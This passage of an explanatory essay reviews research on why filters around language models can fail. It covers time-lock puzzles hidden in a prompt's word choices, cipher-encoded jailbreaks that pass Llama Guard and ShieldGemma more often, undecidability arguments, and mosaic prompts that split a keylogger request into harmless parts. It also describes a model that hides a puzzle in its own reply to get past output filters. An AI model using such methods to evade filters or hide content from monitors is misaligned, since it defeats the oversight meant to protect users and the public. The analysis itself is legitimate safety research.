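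The puzzle starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q. The setter publishes their product n and a number r, and the solution is what remains after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

Someone who doesn't know p and q must do the t squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The setter can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Ten squarings give the same number. In a real puzzle the primes are very large, and t is as large as the setter wants.

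The attack hides a harmful request inside an innocent one.

1. The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random bits.
2. The attacker has a language model write an innocent prompt, but supplies the bits from step 1 in place of the random numbers used for sampling.
3. The target model knows which language model wrote the prompt, so it can work backwards from the chosen words to the bits. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

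For example, if the innocent prompt is equally likely to begin with "Hello" or "Hi", the greeting reveals one bit. A filter without time for t squarings can't distinguish the attacker's bits from random ones, so it can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones either and has to let both through or block both.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hold the hidden bits. The most restrictive condition is that the target model performs step 3. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does, and prove that no efficient prompt filter exists for some models. They do not prove that any existing chatbot is one of those models.

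They concede that the constructed model is contrived, but reply that an outside regulator's filter would have to work on every model, whatever its internals. They also cite a flaw in Ethereum, a system for digital contracts, that looked artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment that bears more directly on chatbots. Llama Guard, an open filter with 8 billion parameters, let through 34.4% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. When the researchers wrote the prompts in a simple cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, it let through 88.1%. For ShieldGemma, a smaller filter, the share rose from 79.5% to 91.9%.

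These rates count prompts that passed the filter, whether or not a model then decoded and answered them. The researchers show only two examples of the full attack on a major commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company can also reject text that its filter can't read, but this wouldn't work in the theorem's setting, where the hidden prompt looks like ordinary text.

A second theorem covers output filters, even those more powerful than the model. The model hides a puzzle in the wording of its reply, and Ball and colleagues define harm by a measure that solves the puzzle and classifies the reply by what it contains. The puzzle takes too long for any practical filter to solve, so neither the filter nor the model can compute the measure. This is meant to represent harm that shows only in the long run, as with a business plan whose savings come from quietly excluding certain customers.

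This does not describe most jailbreaks well. A user who wants instructions must be able to read and follow them, so the harmful content can't be locked in a puzzle that nobody has time to solve. Ball and colleagues themselves say that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

Both theorems concern filters outside the model, so they don't cover Anthropic's probe, which reads the protected model's activations. If the model decodes a hidden request, its activations should contain traces of the decoded text, although no theorem guarantees that a probe would find them.

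### Undecidable programs and coded replies

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued earlier, in *LLM Censorship*, that filtering by meaning can't work in general. Their first argument concerns replies that contain programs. If a checker could tell whether any given program would ever erase a disk, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that simulates P without letting it erase the disk, then erases the disk if P finishes, and run the checker on that. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

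The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A filter can still block whatever it can't verify, though it will then block some harmless code too. Malware detection has the same theoretical limit, and companies still find it worth using. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably.

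Their second argument applies to replies of limited length. If a text is forbidden, they reason, an encrypted copy should be forbidden too if the user can decrypt it. For any permitted text x and any forbidden text y of limited length, some code turns y into x, and a user who knows that code could decode x to get y. A filter that has no information about which codes the user knows must therefore forbid x. The same holds for every permitted text, so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

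The weak point of this argument is that it allows any code. A code that turns a particular recipe into a particular weather report has to contain the recipe, and a user who already has the recipe doesn't need the model. A real attacker must choose a general method, such as a cipher, before seeing the answer. The encoded reply then usually looks strange, and the prompt has to explain the method to the model.

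An exchange classifier reads the prompt and reply together, so its input includes that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility proof doesn't cover such filters, although the argument about programs still applies to them. The "food flavorings" attack puts their idea into practice, and it worked best against a classifier that read only the reply. The model must also be good enough at the code to give a useful answer. The drop in Claude Opus 4's science score shows that this was still an obstacle for some disguises, though it may shrink as models improve.

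### Assembling an answer from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument, which needs no code, concerns what they call a mosaic prompt. A user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and puts the answers together. In one example, a user who wants a program that secretly records what somebody types asks for an email inviting the reader to open an attachment, then a function that records keystrokes, and finally a function that sends a file to a server. Each part has legitimate uses. Only the combination is harmful, and no filter ever checks it. The researchers note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his laws of robotics, where several robots each perform an innocent step in a poisoning.

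In the extreme case, each part is a single bit, as when a user extracts a text by asking yes-or-no questions. This works only if the prompt filter permits such questions and the model can work out the whole text and then report a chosen bit of it.

Splitting also requires the attacker to know which parts are needed and how they fit together. In a difficult technical project, this knowledge may be most of what a beginner lacks. The attack is therefore more useful to a competent programmer who wants to save time than to a novice who wants a weapon.

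Sharma and colleagues also consider how blocking some replies affects a process with many steps. Their best attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a ten-step project had a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration, and it may overstate the protection, because a person can try again after a refusal or look up a missing step elsewhere.

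A filter can catch a split request within one conversation if it reads the whole exchange, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. If the parts are spread over several conversations, the system needs access to the user's earlier requests, and the cross-conversation context that OpenAI describes for Astra may help. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing such measures from computer security, including access controls and user monitoring. An attacker can avoid these measures by dividing the parts among several companies' models, because each company sees only its own share of the requests.
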